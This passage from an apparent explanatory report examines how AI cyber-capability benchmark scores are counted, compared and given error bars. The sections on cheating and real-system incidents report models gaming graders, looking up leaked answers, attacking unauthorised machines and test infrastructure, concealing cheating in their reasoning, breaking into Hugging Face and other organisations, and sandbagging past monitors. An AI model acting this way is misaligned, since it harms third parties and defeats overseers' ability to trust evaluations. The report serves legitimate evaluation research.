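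How the tester counts success had a larger effect in May. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but only 157 of them through the flaw that the task specified. Opus 4.6 captured 36, including 15 through the specified flaw. Mythos Preview therefore solved about six times as many tasks as Opus 4.6 if every flag counts, and more than ten times as many if only flags captured through the specified flaw count. Cheng and colleagues publish both counts, so readers can choose the one that fits their question. The stricter count is better for measuring whether a model can exploit a given flaw, but an attacker could use either kind of success.

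Scores also depend on which of the target's defences are on. *ExploitGym* (2026) explains that testers can switch individual protections on or off, including the V8 sandbox. Anthropic's May results come from runs with the protections off, whereas ExploitBench keeps V8's sandbox on. Lee and Brumley consider an ExploitGym success against V8 without the sandbox roughly equal to tier 3 on their own ladder. A model could therefore do well on ExploitGym's V8 tasks and still complete no exploits in ExploitBench.

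Readers can sometimes calculate how much a missing task could change a score. The GPT-6 Astra results cover ten scenarios from Irregular's CyScenarioBench, but Anthropic ran only nine for its Opus 5 card, where Mythos 5 averaged 47.0%. If those nine are among Irregular's ten, adding the tenth would put Mythos 5's average between 42.3% and 52.3%. That whole range is above GPT-5.6 Sol's 27% and below Astra's 59%, so the missing scenario alone can't change the order of the three models, though differences in scaffold or budget still could.

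AISI first reported a score of 73% for Mythos Preview on its expert puzzles, and later reported 68.6%. The later score fits five attempts at each of 21 puzzles. The first could be 77 successes in 105 attempts at the same puzzles, which would mean the model did slightly worse on the same test the second time. It could also be 29 successes in 40 attempts (72.5%) at the eight expert puzzles in AISI's fixed subset, which would mean the two scores come from different tests. The percentages alone aren't enough to tell which of these happened, or whether something else changed.

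### Graders and checkpoints

Grader errors can change a score even when the model's answers stay the same. SEC-Bench Pro's public grader runs the model's input on the vulnerable, patched and latest versions of the software, and tries to determine whether the fault lies in the intended part of the source code. OpenAI found that this grader's errors capped the scores models could reach.

OpenAI's replacement is an AI agent that reads the record of the attempt and tests whether repairing the intended source files stops the input from working. OpenAI also sent the improvement to the benchmark's maintainers. AI graders may judge the same answer differently on another day, which is why Lee and Brumley avoid them. But a fixed program can be consistently wrong, so OpenAI's choice is reasonable if it checks a sample of the agent's decisions by hand.

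A model can change while its name stays the same. Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts in April, and a newer checkpoint later completed it in six of ten. With so few attempts, some of the improvement may be luck. Anthropic gave AISI an earlier version of Opus 5 but ran most of its own tests on the final one, so the results in the Opus 5 system card don't all come from the same version.

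Scores for the same model can also differ because the model was updated after release. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its comparison scores for earlier models may come from later versions of those models, and may differ from the scores it published at launch. Readers therefore need Sol's own card to see what Sol could do at launch.

### When two scores can be compared directly

Two published scores are directly comparable if the testers

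- used the same tasks, in the same version of the benchmark and with the same defences on the targets;
- counted success by the same rule and pooled the same number of attempts, if they pooled any;
- set the same budget, including any time limit behind the main one;
- used the same scaffold, with or without reminders;
- had the filters in the same state;
- used the same grader; and
- identified the version of each model.

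Scores that one tester reports in one table usually meet most of these conditions, and scores from separate documents can too. Anthropic's ExploitBench results for Mythos 5 in July and Mythos 5.1 in September both come from five attempts per flaw in each of two modes, with 300 turns, the benchmark makers' scaffold, and filters off. The average with reminders rose from 10.80 milestones to 12.61, and the number of complete exploits in 410 attempts rose from 132 to 222. A reader would only need to confirm that the time limit was still 12 hours.

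Who ran the test matters less if others can check the work. Lee and Brumley state in their paper that Anthropic had no involvement in the measurements, but on their website they say that Anthropic ran its own models with the public code and returned the records, which the two researchers then audited and reproduced. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, also say that the company ran the models.

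When two scores fail one of the conditions, detailed records of the runs are the most useful remedy. Lee and Brumley publish the milestones from their runs, and *ExploitBench results*, an unofficial archive, collects scores with transcripts and run details. If a record shows which milestones each attempt reached, anyone can recalculate the score under another tester's rule. Recalculating can't show what the model would have done with a larger budget or a different scaffold, so someone has to run the test again to find out.

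## How are cheating, leaked answers and faulty test environments reported?

Running a test again does not correct a fault in the test itself. For example, a model might be able to solve 40% of a benchmark's 100 tasks without cheating, but also have access to a website with the answers to ten of them. If it looks up all ten and solves 40% of the other 90, it scores 46%. Making 50 attempts per task instead of five would narrow the confidence interval, but around 46% rather than 40%, because the interval only reflects chance and the leaked answers help in every attempt.

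Other faults lower the score. If ten of the 100 tasks are broken and unsolvable, the same model scores 36%, again no matter how many attempts it gets. Someone has to inspect the tasks or read the transcripts to find such faults.

### Leaked answers and fooled graders

In 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI described how the institute used an AI tool to search its old transcripts for cheating. They say a model cheats when it solves a task by exploiting a gap between what the task is meant to measure and how the tester built it. In *solution contamination*, the model gets information that reveals the answer and that it wouldn't have in the real situation. In *grader gaming*, it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the intended task.

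CAISI found solution contamination in Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from past hacking competitions. Agents had discovered a flag accidentally left in a task's configuration file. Models with internet access also found walkthroughs posted after the competitions, some of which included the flag. CAISI confirmed three such solutions by GPT-5 and one by o3, an older OpenAI model. Because the model looks up the answer during the test, this can happen even with tasks newer than its training data.

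The grader gaming occurred in CVE-Bench, where a model must exploit a known flaw to cause a specified effect on a server, such as making it stop responding. Some models instead overloaded the server with data, which had the same effect. CAISI found successful cheating in at least 4.8% of the CVE-Bench transcripts, compared with 0.3% for Cybench. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench had only 15 tasks, so a loophole in one task can add up to 6.7 percentage points to a score. Several models found loopholes in the same few tasks.

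That is more than many of the gaps testers report. For example, in CAISI's results table for Kimi K2 Thinking, Opus 4 led GPT-5 by 1.1 points on CVE-Bench. Opus 4 is one of the models CAISI caught using the loopholes, so the loopholes could account for the whole lead, unless CAISI closed them before those runs.

Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models in one of CAISI's comparisons tried to guess Cybench flags, and none guessed right. So the number of times a model tries to cheat is a poor guide to how much its score is inflated.

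### How often models try prohibited shortcuts

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cyber tasks where they had to retrieve a flag. AISI counted an attempt as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope or broke its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut. It did not prompt any model to cheat. AISI used an AI monitor to look for cheating in each model's reasoning and actions. It adjusted the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and used examples of cheating that people had identified to estimate how much cheating the monitor missed. Because the monitor can miss cases, AISI treats the cheating rates as lower bounds.

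All five models AISI tested tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates as 14.1% of attempts for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Mythos Preview. All five percentages fit a total of 475 attempts per model, which equals five attempts at each of 95 tasks, the number in AISI's puzzle suite in April. AISI saw no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks the details of training matter more.

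Common shortcuts included searching the internet for solutions, attacking machines that weren't the target, and probing the test software for the answer. AISI says it manually reviews the transcripts for all its published capability results and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in them. This assurance depends on how well the review catches cheating, and AISI warns that its methods may become less effective as models improve.

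Asking a model about its behaviour isn't a reliable way to identify cheating, since the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't reveal it either. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of its cases.

AISI's most striking case involved a task that was impossible to solve because AISI had misconfigured it. The model kept trying, to the point of attempting to get into AISI's test infrastructure from an outside service, which set off a security alert. A broken task can therefore distort a test both by causing honest attempts to fail and by making the model more likely to try a shortcut.

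### Astra's perfect score and a newer set of flaws

A model can also know an answer before the test begins, because its training data may include published flaws and exploits. OpenAI gives an example from ExploitBench, where GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. Astra received the description and patch for one flaw and failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different published flaw and used that to run arbitrary code. Its success on this task therefore doesn't show that it could exploit the flaw it was given.

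OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's launch post, gives scores for both the original benchmark and OpenAI's private update, whose flaws are newer than Astra's training data:

| | Original ExploitBench | Flaws from June–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of flaws | 41 | 20 |
| What the score counts | Milestones pooled over five attempts, with full credit for arbitrary code execution | Arbitrary code execution only |
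| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5%, or 11.5% with fewer limits |

The two columns use different scoring rules, so the 61-point drop in Astra's score doesn't show that memory had inflated it by that much. All three percentages for the newer flaws fit a total of 200 attempts, ten at each flaw, so they are probably shares of single attempts. If Astra had a 39% chance on every flaw, it would exploit 1 − 0.61^5, or about 92%, of them at least once in five attempts. If it always succeeded on some flaws and never on the others, the figure would stay at 39%. Counting a flaw as exploited when any of five attempts succeeds could therefore explain between 0 and 53 of the 61 points.

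The newer tasks may also be harder. They use high-severity flaws from 13 recent versions of Chrome, and OpenAI warns that some may not permit arbitrary code execution under the test's conditions. If four of the 20 tasks did not permit it, the highest possible score would be 80%. To measure the effect of memory alone, OpenAI would have to score old and new flaws by the same rule and match them for difficulty.

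The comparison on the newer flaws is more useful. OpenAI's results table lists 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for Sol, a ratio of seven to one. OpenAI explains in a footnote that the benchmark's 300-turn limit held Sol back and that Sol reached 11.5% with fewer limits, which reduces the ratio to a little over three to one. Either way, Astra is far ahead on flaws that were not public when its training data ended, so memory of old exploits can't be the only reason it beats Sol. Astra also leads by a wide margin on SRE-Bench, which uses privately developed programs to avoid contamination, scoring 88.0% to Sol's 55.9% in a single attempt.

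### What happens to a disqualified attempt

When testers catch a model cheating, they have to decide how to record the attempt. For example, a monitor flagged 67 of GPT-5.4's 475 attempts. Suppose that 240 of the 475 were honest successes and that the tester disqualified all 67 flagged attempts.

| Treatment of the 67 attempts | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 240 / 475 | 50.5% |
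| Drop them | 240 / 408 | 58.8% |
| Repeat them, with 20 honest successes | 260 / 475 | 54.7% |

Dropping the attempts in which a model cheated probably inflates its score, because cheating helps most on tasks the model can't solve. If it cheats in every attempt at a task, that task is left out of its score but still counts for other models, so they face a harder test. Dropping these attempts is therefore different from dropping a run that an infrastructure fault interrupted, as AISI did with GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy.

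Counting cheating attempts as failures is simple and keeps the set of tasks the same for every model. But it can underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, which is a serious error if the test is meant to measure how dangerous the model is. Testers also need a rule for a model that tries a shortcut, fails, and then solves the task as intended. The best solution is to publish the score under more than one rule, as Cheng and colleagues did when they reported one score for all captured flags and another for flags captured through the intended flaw.

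OpenAI states in the Astra card that a flag captured by an unintended route in ExploitGym earns no credit, and that an attempt classified as cheating by an AI judge in PostTrainBench Lite, a test of AI research, scores zero. AISI doesn't say in its post on cheating whether it counts such attempts as failures, drops them or repeats them.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July the company's internal version of ExploitGym did not yet check whether an agent had exploited the intended flaw, although the public version did. Most of the agents involved in the incident had already obtained the correct flag by cheating, which this grader would have accepted. Any earlier ExploitGym score from the same grader could therefore be too high.

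### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in its cyber tests had got onto the internet without permission and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The models were mainly trying to look up solutions to ExploitGym. Anthropic then searched its records and found that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. A few days later, AISI discovered a case in its own testing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta has disclosed a similar problem.

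| Disclosure | Records searched | Affected |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30 July | 141,006 runs | 6 runs in 3 incidents |
| AISI, August | 122 runs | 10 runs, with 19 unsanctioned actions |
| Anthropic, later assessment | About 481 million transcripts | 7 runs in 4 incidents |

The affected shares, about 8% for AISI and one in 23,500 for Anthropic's first search, can't be used to compare how dangerous the testing was, because they are shares of different sets of runs. AISI counted the runs of a single evaluation in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) counts every run in which Claude could have got onto the internet. When Anthropic later widened its search to include many non-cyber tests and training records, the affected share fell about 3,000-fold, although the number of known incidents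 had gone up. The number of incidents and a description of what was searched are more informative than the percentage.

AISI reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind, so the actions were not independent. OpenAI's agents also shared discoveries between runs that were supposed to be separate. Formulas that assume independent attempts, such as the one for pass@k, don't apply when one attempt can build on another.

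According to figures Axios quotes from OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and could read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. These figures show how far the intrusion went, but not the share of runs in which agents took part in it.

OpenAI reports that its models had never correctly solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed with each other during the incident came from this group. In some of AISI's runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable without going out of scope. However, AISI also saw the behaviour in runs where the agent had the right instructions, so faulty tasks explain only part of it.

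Such a problem can go unnoticed for months, as it did at Anthropic. The company began its search on 23 July, found three incidents the next day, told the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July, but the earliest of those runs dated from April. The first search missed an incident from January, which Anthropic discovered in August after it came across more transcripts while preparing material for METR's independent review. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, two days after a security alert, but one of its teams had seen disallowed internet access in late May. AISI stopped its runs within about an hour of finding the problem on 28 July.

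Anthropic has also corrected its July interpretation, in which it attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures because the models had referred to the real internet as a simulation. It later concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. METR and the research organisation Redwood Research have published an independent report on the OpenAI incident, and AISI also plans a review by METR.

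None of this shows whether the published scores are sound. Anthropic says it carefully audited its CyberGym and ExploitBench records for signs of harm, but a model can inflate its score without causing harm by looking up a published exploit. Anthropic also doesn't say in its July post whether any of the six runs contributed to a published result.

The incidents will probably make future scores harder to compare with old ones. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access, and is adding live monitoring and checks that each task has a solution. Models may score lower without access to online tools and information, even if their abilities haven't changed.

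### Models that suspect a test

Models often suspect that they are being tested, and this could raise or lower a cyber score. A model that thinks its target is simulated may attack it more freely than it would a real one. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag without its monitors detecting it. But OpenAI had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so the finding is not evidence that Astra sandbagged in its cyber tests.

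Good behaviour is also harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. In a test that OpenAI based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI lists awareness of being tested as a limitation of its alignment results, so Astra may be less careful when it believes it isn't being tested.

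## What does the error bar on a cyber score cover?

An error bar covers only chance, not faults such as leaked answers. Chance affects a cyber score in two ways. The benchmark's makers could have chosen other tasks of the same kind, which might have been easier or harder for the model. The model could also have done better or worse on the same tasks in another attempt. Some error bars cover both sources of chance, others cover only the variation between attempts, and a few cover neither properly.

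### From one attempt to a 95% interval

Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0. If a model succeeds with probability p, its long-run average is p. A success lies 1 − p above that average and a failure lies p below it. The variance, which is the average squared distance, is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n. The square root of what remains is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the score that unlimited data would give:

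standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Nobody knows the true p, so testers use the measured score. GLM-5.2 scored 39.3% on the 285 puzzles of CTF-Archive. The formula gives √(0.393 × 0.607 / 285) = 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points, which matches CAISI's reported 39.3 ± 2.9. The error bars on the other three complete scores for this benchmark also match the formula. All four scores correspond to a whole number of solved puzzles (112 for GLM-5.2), so CAISI probably made one attempt per puzzle. Because n is under a square root, CAISI would need four times as many puzzles, 1,140, to halve the error.

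A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score. According to the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results closely follows a bell curve, or normal distribution, and 95% of that curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. If CAISI repeated the study many times with fresh puzzles, about 95% of the scores would land within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so about 95% of the intervals would contain it. For GLM-5.2, the 95% interval runs from 33.6% to 45.0%. The bars on CAISI's cyber benchmark chart extend only one standard error to each side, so they would contain the true value about 68% of the time.

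The 95% in a 95% confidence interval is how often, over many studies, the method produces an interval that contains the true value. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) notes that people often misread it as the chance that the true value lies inside the one interval they are looking at. A Bayesian credible interval does give that chance, but to calculate it the tester must assume how likely each possible score was before the test.

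### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The right width for an interval depends on what the tester wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two quantities that testers often report as the same percentage. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on exactly the tasks in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar tasks. When someone reruns a fixed benchmark, only random variation in the model's attempts can change the score, so an interval for benchmark accuracy needs to cover only that variation. An interval for generalized accuracy must also cover variation from the choice of tasks, so it is wider.

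Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how the two kinds of chance add up. Let x be the model's chance of solving a particular task. For pass-or-fail tasks, the variance of a single result splits into

p(1 − p) = variance of x between tasks + average of x(1 − x)

where the variance of x comes from the choice of tasks and the average of x(1 − x) from luck. Suppose GLM-5.2 always solves the same 112 puzzles and never solves the others. Luck then plays no part, and a rerun would give 39.3% again. The error would be zero for benchmark accuracy but still 2.9 points for generalized accuracy. If GLM-5.2 instead had a 39.3% chance on every puzzle, luck would explain all of the variance and both errors would be 2.9 points. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but one attempt per puzzle can't reveal where.

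CAISI's ± 2.9 therefore suits generalized accuracy but is probably too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guide, describes the same pattern on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

Judging what a model could do to real targets usually requires generalized accuracy, because attackers don't choose their targets from a benchmark. Benchmark accuracy is enough for checking whether a second tester has reproduced a published score.

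However, "similar tasks" is vague. Miller calls the wider population hypothetical, infinite and unseen, and no benchmark maker draws tasks from it at random. The 41 flaws in ExploitBench all come from V8, so an interval for generalized accuracy covers other V8 flaws that the benchmark's makers might have chosen. No formula can extend that interval to flaws in the Linux kernel.

### Why more attempts help only up to a point

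With K attempts at each of n tasks, the standard error for generalized accuracy is

√((variance of x + average of x(1 − x) / K) / n)

Increasing K, the number of attempts per task, reduces only the part of the variance due to luck. In an example by Miller, the chances of solving each task are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the variance between tasks is 1/12 and the part due to luck is 1/6 with one attempt per task. Two attempts per task reduce the total variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two thirds.

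The table applies this example to a benchmark of 95 tasks, the size of AISI's puzzle suite in April. The last column shows the result when a tester uses the simple formula and counts every attempt as a separate task.

| Attempts per task | Error for generalized accuracy | Error for benchmark accuracy | Simple formula, all attempts pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 points | 4.2 points | 5.1 points |
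| 5 | 3.5 points | 1.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.2 points | 1.3 points | 1.6 points |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |

Going from five attempts per task to 100 makes the test 20 times as expensive but reduces the error for generalized accuracy by only half a point. Doubling the number of tasks to 190, with five attempts at each, would reduce it by a full point. Miller warns against the pooled calculation because several answers to one question are not independent draws from the population. With five attempts per task, the pooled calculation understates the error for generalized accuracy by a third.

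Testers could also make the model less random by lowering its temperature setting, but Miller advises against this. The model might then always solve a task it used to solve 60% of the time, and always fail one it used to solve 40% of the time. This removes the luck but increases the differences between tasks, whose variance triples in one of Miller's examples.

### What mixed models add

Keller and colleagues also recommend a generalized linear mixed model, which uses the data more efficiently. It estimates an ability for each AI system and a difficulty for each question, and treats the difficulties as random draws from a population. Because it analyses many systems together, it can use all their results to estimate how hard each question is. Keller and colleagues tried it on 22 language models and three benchmarks. When its assumptions fit the data, it gave similar estimates of generalized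 accuracy to simple averaging, with narrower intervals.

Mixed models also separate inconsistent answers to the same question from differences between questions. NIST gives an example from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tests. The language models averaged about 83% on both word problems about tables and questions about whether arguments were valid. They answered each table question more consistently than each validity question, but their performance varied more from one table question to the next. Two sets of cyber puzzles with the same average score could differ in the same way, which would matter to an attacker who can try again.

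The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as how the difficulties are distributed. NIST says the method provides some ways to check these assumptions. But none of the three benchmarks was about hacking, and a cyber benchmark with only a few dozen tasks would give testers much less data for the checks.

### CAISI's error bars on ExploitBench

CAISI gives GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score as 21.4 ± 0.9. The 0.9 error is a third of the error on CTF-Archive, although ExploitBench has only 41 flaws and CTF-Archive has 285 puzzles. CAISI labels the bars as standard errors but doesn't say how it calculated them, so the explanation below is an inference from the printed numbers.

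Each of the 41 flaws has 16 milestones, so one attempt at every flaw produces 656 results. The middle columns apply the simple formula to two, three and four attempts per flaw, as if every milestone in every attempt were independent.

| Model and score | Printed error | Two attempts | Three attempts | Four attempts | Each flaw all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 57.2% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 7.7 |
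| GPT-5.5, 40.7% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 7.7 |
| Opus 4.8, 38.1% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 7.6 |
| GLM-5.2, 21.4% | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 6.4 |

Only three attempts per task, or 1,968 results in total, match all four printed error bars. CAISI's results on a mathematics benchmark with 55 problems follow the same pattern. GLM-5.2's score of 95.5 ± 1.4 on that benchmark fits 220 independent answers, or four per problem.

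The milestones in ExploitBench are not independent. A model that can't trigger a flaw can't use it to write to memory, and a model that fails on a flaw in one attempt will often fail on it in the next. In the extreme case, a model would earn either all or none of the 48 milestones on a flaw over three attempts. CAISI would then have only 41 independent results, and the error for GLM-5.2 would be √(0.214 × 0.786 / 41), or about 6.4 points, seven times the printed figure.

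The real error for generalized accuracy lies between these extremes. Lee and Brumley's counts of the flaws each model reached at each tier in three attempts allow a rough estimate. If a model that reaches a tier earns every milestone up to and including it, the variation in scores across flaws implies a standard error of about 4.7 points for Mythos Preview and 3.4 for GPT-5.5. CAISI reports an error of 1.1 points for both models.

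CAISI's figure may be about right for benchmark accuracy, where the only source of error is chance variation between attempts. That variation would produce an error of 0.9 points if a typical attempt landed about 1.6 milestones from GLM-5.2's average on the same flaw. Readers would need the results of individual attempts to check this.

### Tasks that share a source

Statisticians call a group of related results a cluster. The standard correction multiplies the simple standard error by

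√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of results in each cluster and ρ measures how alike they are. If ρ is 0, results from the same cluster are no more alike than results from different clusters. If ρ is 1, they are identical. Three attempts at an ExploitBench flaw produce 48 results, so even a weak correlation of 0.1 would raise GLM-5.2's error from 0.9 points to 2.2, and a correlation of 0.5 would raise it to 4.6.

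*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measures the effect on school mathematics problems generated from templates. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and recorded how much the score varied. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The simple 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, so the share that contained the true value fell from 99% to 51%.

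Clustering is sometimes less serious. Qiu also studied coding tasks from 12 software repositories, where tasks from the same repository were much less alike. Taking 40 tasks from two repositories instead of drawing them at random raised the standard deviation only from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

In cybersecurity, SRE-Bench is a clear case of shared sources, because its 262 binaries come from just 19 programs. Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, report a success rate for every program, based on four attempts per binary (1,048 in total) without filters. Readers can therefore calculate a clustered standard error with Miller's method:

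clustered standard error = √(Σ (n_c (p_c − p))²) / N

Here n_c is the number of binaries made from program c, p_c is the model's score on them, p is its overall score and N is 262. The sum runs over the 19 programs. If a model does unusually well on one program, the deviations for all the binaries from that program are added together before squaring, so they count as one large deviation instead of 16 small ones.

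| What counts as independent | GPT-5.6 Sol, 55.8% | GPT-6 Astra, 88.0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048 attempts | 1.5 points | 1.0 points |
| 262 binaries | 2.4 to 2.9 points | 1.4 points |
| 19 programs | 9.7 points | 4.0 points |
| 19 programs, with the mix of program types fixed | 2.3 points | 3.2 points |

The second row uses the same formula but treats each binary as its own cluster. Spence and colleagues report how many binaries Astra solved in none, one, two, three or all four of its attempts. They don't report this for Sol, but its pass@1 and pass@4 scores limit the error to the range shown.

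Sol's error rises sharply in the third row because its results depend heavily on the type of program. It scored at least 87% on every network-protocol and file-format program, but no more than 38% on any game or piece of malware. If the benchmark's makers had happened to write more games, Sol's score would have been much lower.

But the makers chose the mix of types deliberately. If they wrote 19 new programs with the same mix, the difference between games and file formats would no longer add to the random error, and Sol's error would fall to about 2.3 points. That error suits a claim about these five types of program in these proportions, while 9.7 points is closer to the truth for a claim about reverse-engineering in general. Qiu draws the same distinction with a set of mathematics problems sorted by subject and difficulty. The clustering formula predicted a large error there, but the large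 error disappeared when every draw contained the same mix.

Both estimates for Sol are rough because there are only 19 programs, with three or four of each type. Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters. In Qiu's test with ten templates, 95% intervals computed by resampling whole templates contained the true value only 85% of the time.

None of these error bars covers missing results. When Spence and colleagues tested Astra with its public safeguards on, it often refused, and only 181 of the 262 binaries produced a result they could grade. Astra fully solved 149 of those 181, or 82.3%, with a simple standard error of 2.8 points. If the other 81 binaries counted as failures, the score would be 56.9%, about 25 points lower. Spence and colleagues warn readers not to treat 82.3% as the success rate over all the binaries.

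### Ten attempts, and scores near 0% or 100%

CAISI's table lists GPT-5.5's score on a benchmark of 30 mathematics problems as "100.0 ± 0.0". The simple formula gives an error of zero whenever a model solves all or none of the problems, because p(1 − p) is then zero. Solving 30 problems doesn't prove that a model will never make a mistake.

The formula is also unreliable for less extreme scores when a test has few questions. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, where they knew each model's true ability. With 100 questions, the simple 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often.

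An exact interval, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval, uses the probabilities of the possible counts instead of a bell curve. If a model fails all ten attempts, the upper end is the success rate at which ten failures would have a probability of 2.5%. Solving (1 − p)^10 = 0.025 gives p ≈ 31%. For three successes in ten, the interval runs from 7% to 65%. Three or more successes would have a probability of about 2.5% if the true rate were 7%, and three or fewer would have about the same probability if it were 65%.

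Exact 95% intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but they are often wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an approximation that works well for small samples. The table compares the methods on published results.

| Result | Simple interval | Exact interval | Wilson interval | Kind of chance covered |
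|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 on Doing Life Advanced, 0 of 10 attempts | 0% to 0% | 0% to 31% | 0% to 28% | Luck of the attempts |
| Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, 1 of 10 attempts | −9% to 29% | 0.3% to 45% | 2% to 40% | Luck of the attempts |
| Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, 3 of 10 attempts | 2% to 58% | 7% to 65% | 11% to 60% | Luck of the attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra on CyScenarioBench, 9 of 10 scenarios | 71% to 109% | 55% to 99.7% | 60% to 98% | Choice of scenarios and luck |
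| GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, 41 of 41 flaws | 100% to 100% | 91% to 100% | 91% to 100% | Choice of flaws and luck |

In this table, the simple method produces a negative success rate, one above 100%, and two intervals with no width. The choice between the exact and Wilson intervals makes much less difference. The exact interval is safer for arguing that a model can't do something, because its guarantee holds even for very low success rates.

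Ten failures are weak evidence for such a claim. A tester would need 72 failures in a row to bring the upper end of the exact interval below 5%. AISI reported a cost of $85 for a range run with Opus 4.6, so 72 runs would cost about $6,100. A government institute or a large AI company could afford that for an important claim.

The results on cyber ranges come from repeated attempts at a single network. However many attempts a tester makes, the interval describes only that network, because testing one network can't show how much networks differ. The results on CyScenarioBench and ExploitBench do give some information about similar tasks. But on these benchmarks Irregular and OpenAI both count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, so the intervals don't apply to pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt.

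Small samples and clustering can occur together. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated this case. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts on Anthropic's Firefox 147 test, with five attempts at each of 50 categories of crash. The width of the error bar can depend heavily on how the five failures were distributed across those categories, which Anthropic doesn't report. If all 250 attempts were independent, the exact interval would run from 95% to 99%. If all five failures were in the same category, Mythos 5.1 solved the other 49 every time, and the exact interval for similar crashes would run from 89% to just under 100%.

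## When is a reported difference between two models more than chance?

Readers can't tell whether one model beat another just by looking at the error bars on their two scores. They need the error of the difference. If the two measurements are independent, their variances add up, so

standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

On CTF-Archive, CAISI measured GPT-5.5 at 70.5 ± 2.7 and Mythos Preview at 65.6 ± 2.8. The gap is 4.9 points and its standard error is √(2.7² + 2.8²) = 3.9 points, so it is about 1.3 standard errors. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 12.5 points, so GPT-5.5 could be well ahead on puzzles of this kind or slightly behind.

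Statisticians often report the same result as a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the two models were equally good. Here p is about 0.21. By convention, a difference is "statistically significant" if p is below 0.05, which corresponds to a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors. A p-value of 0.21 does not mean there is a 21% chance that the models are equally good.

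### Comparing the same tasks pair by pair

The calculation above treats the models as if each had received its own random set of 285 puzzles, but both attempted the same ones. If CAISI happened to choose hard puzzles, both scores fell and the gap between them changed less. A paired analysis takes advantage of this by working with the difference on each task. Miller gives the formula

paired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

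where r is the correlation between the two models' results across tasks. If r were 0.5, the error on CTF-Archive would fall from 3.9 points to 2.8. When both models have the same error, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance, which is as good as doubling the number of tasks. (Miller's worked example puts the saving at a third, but the formula gives a half.)

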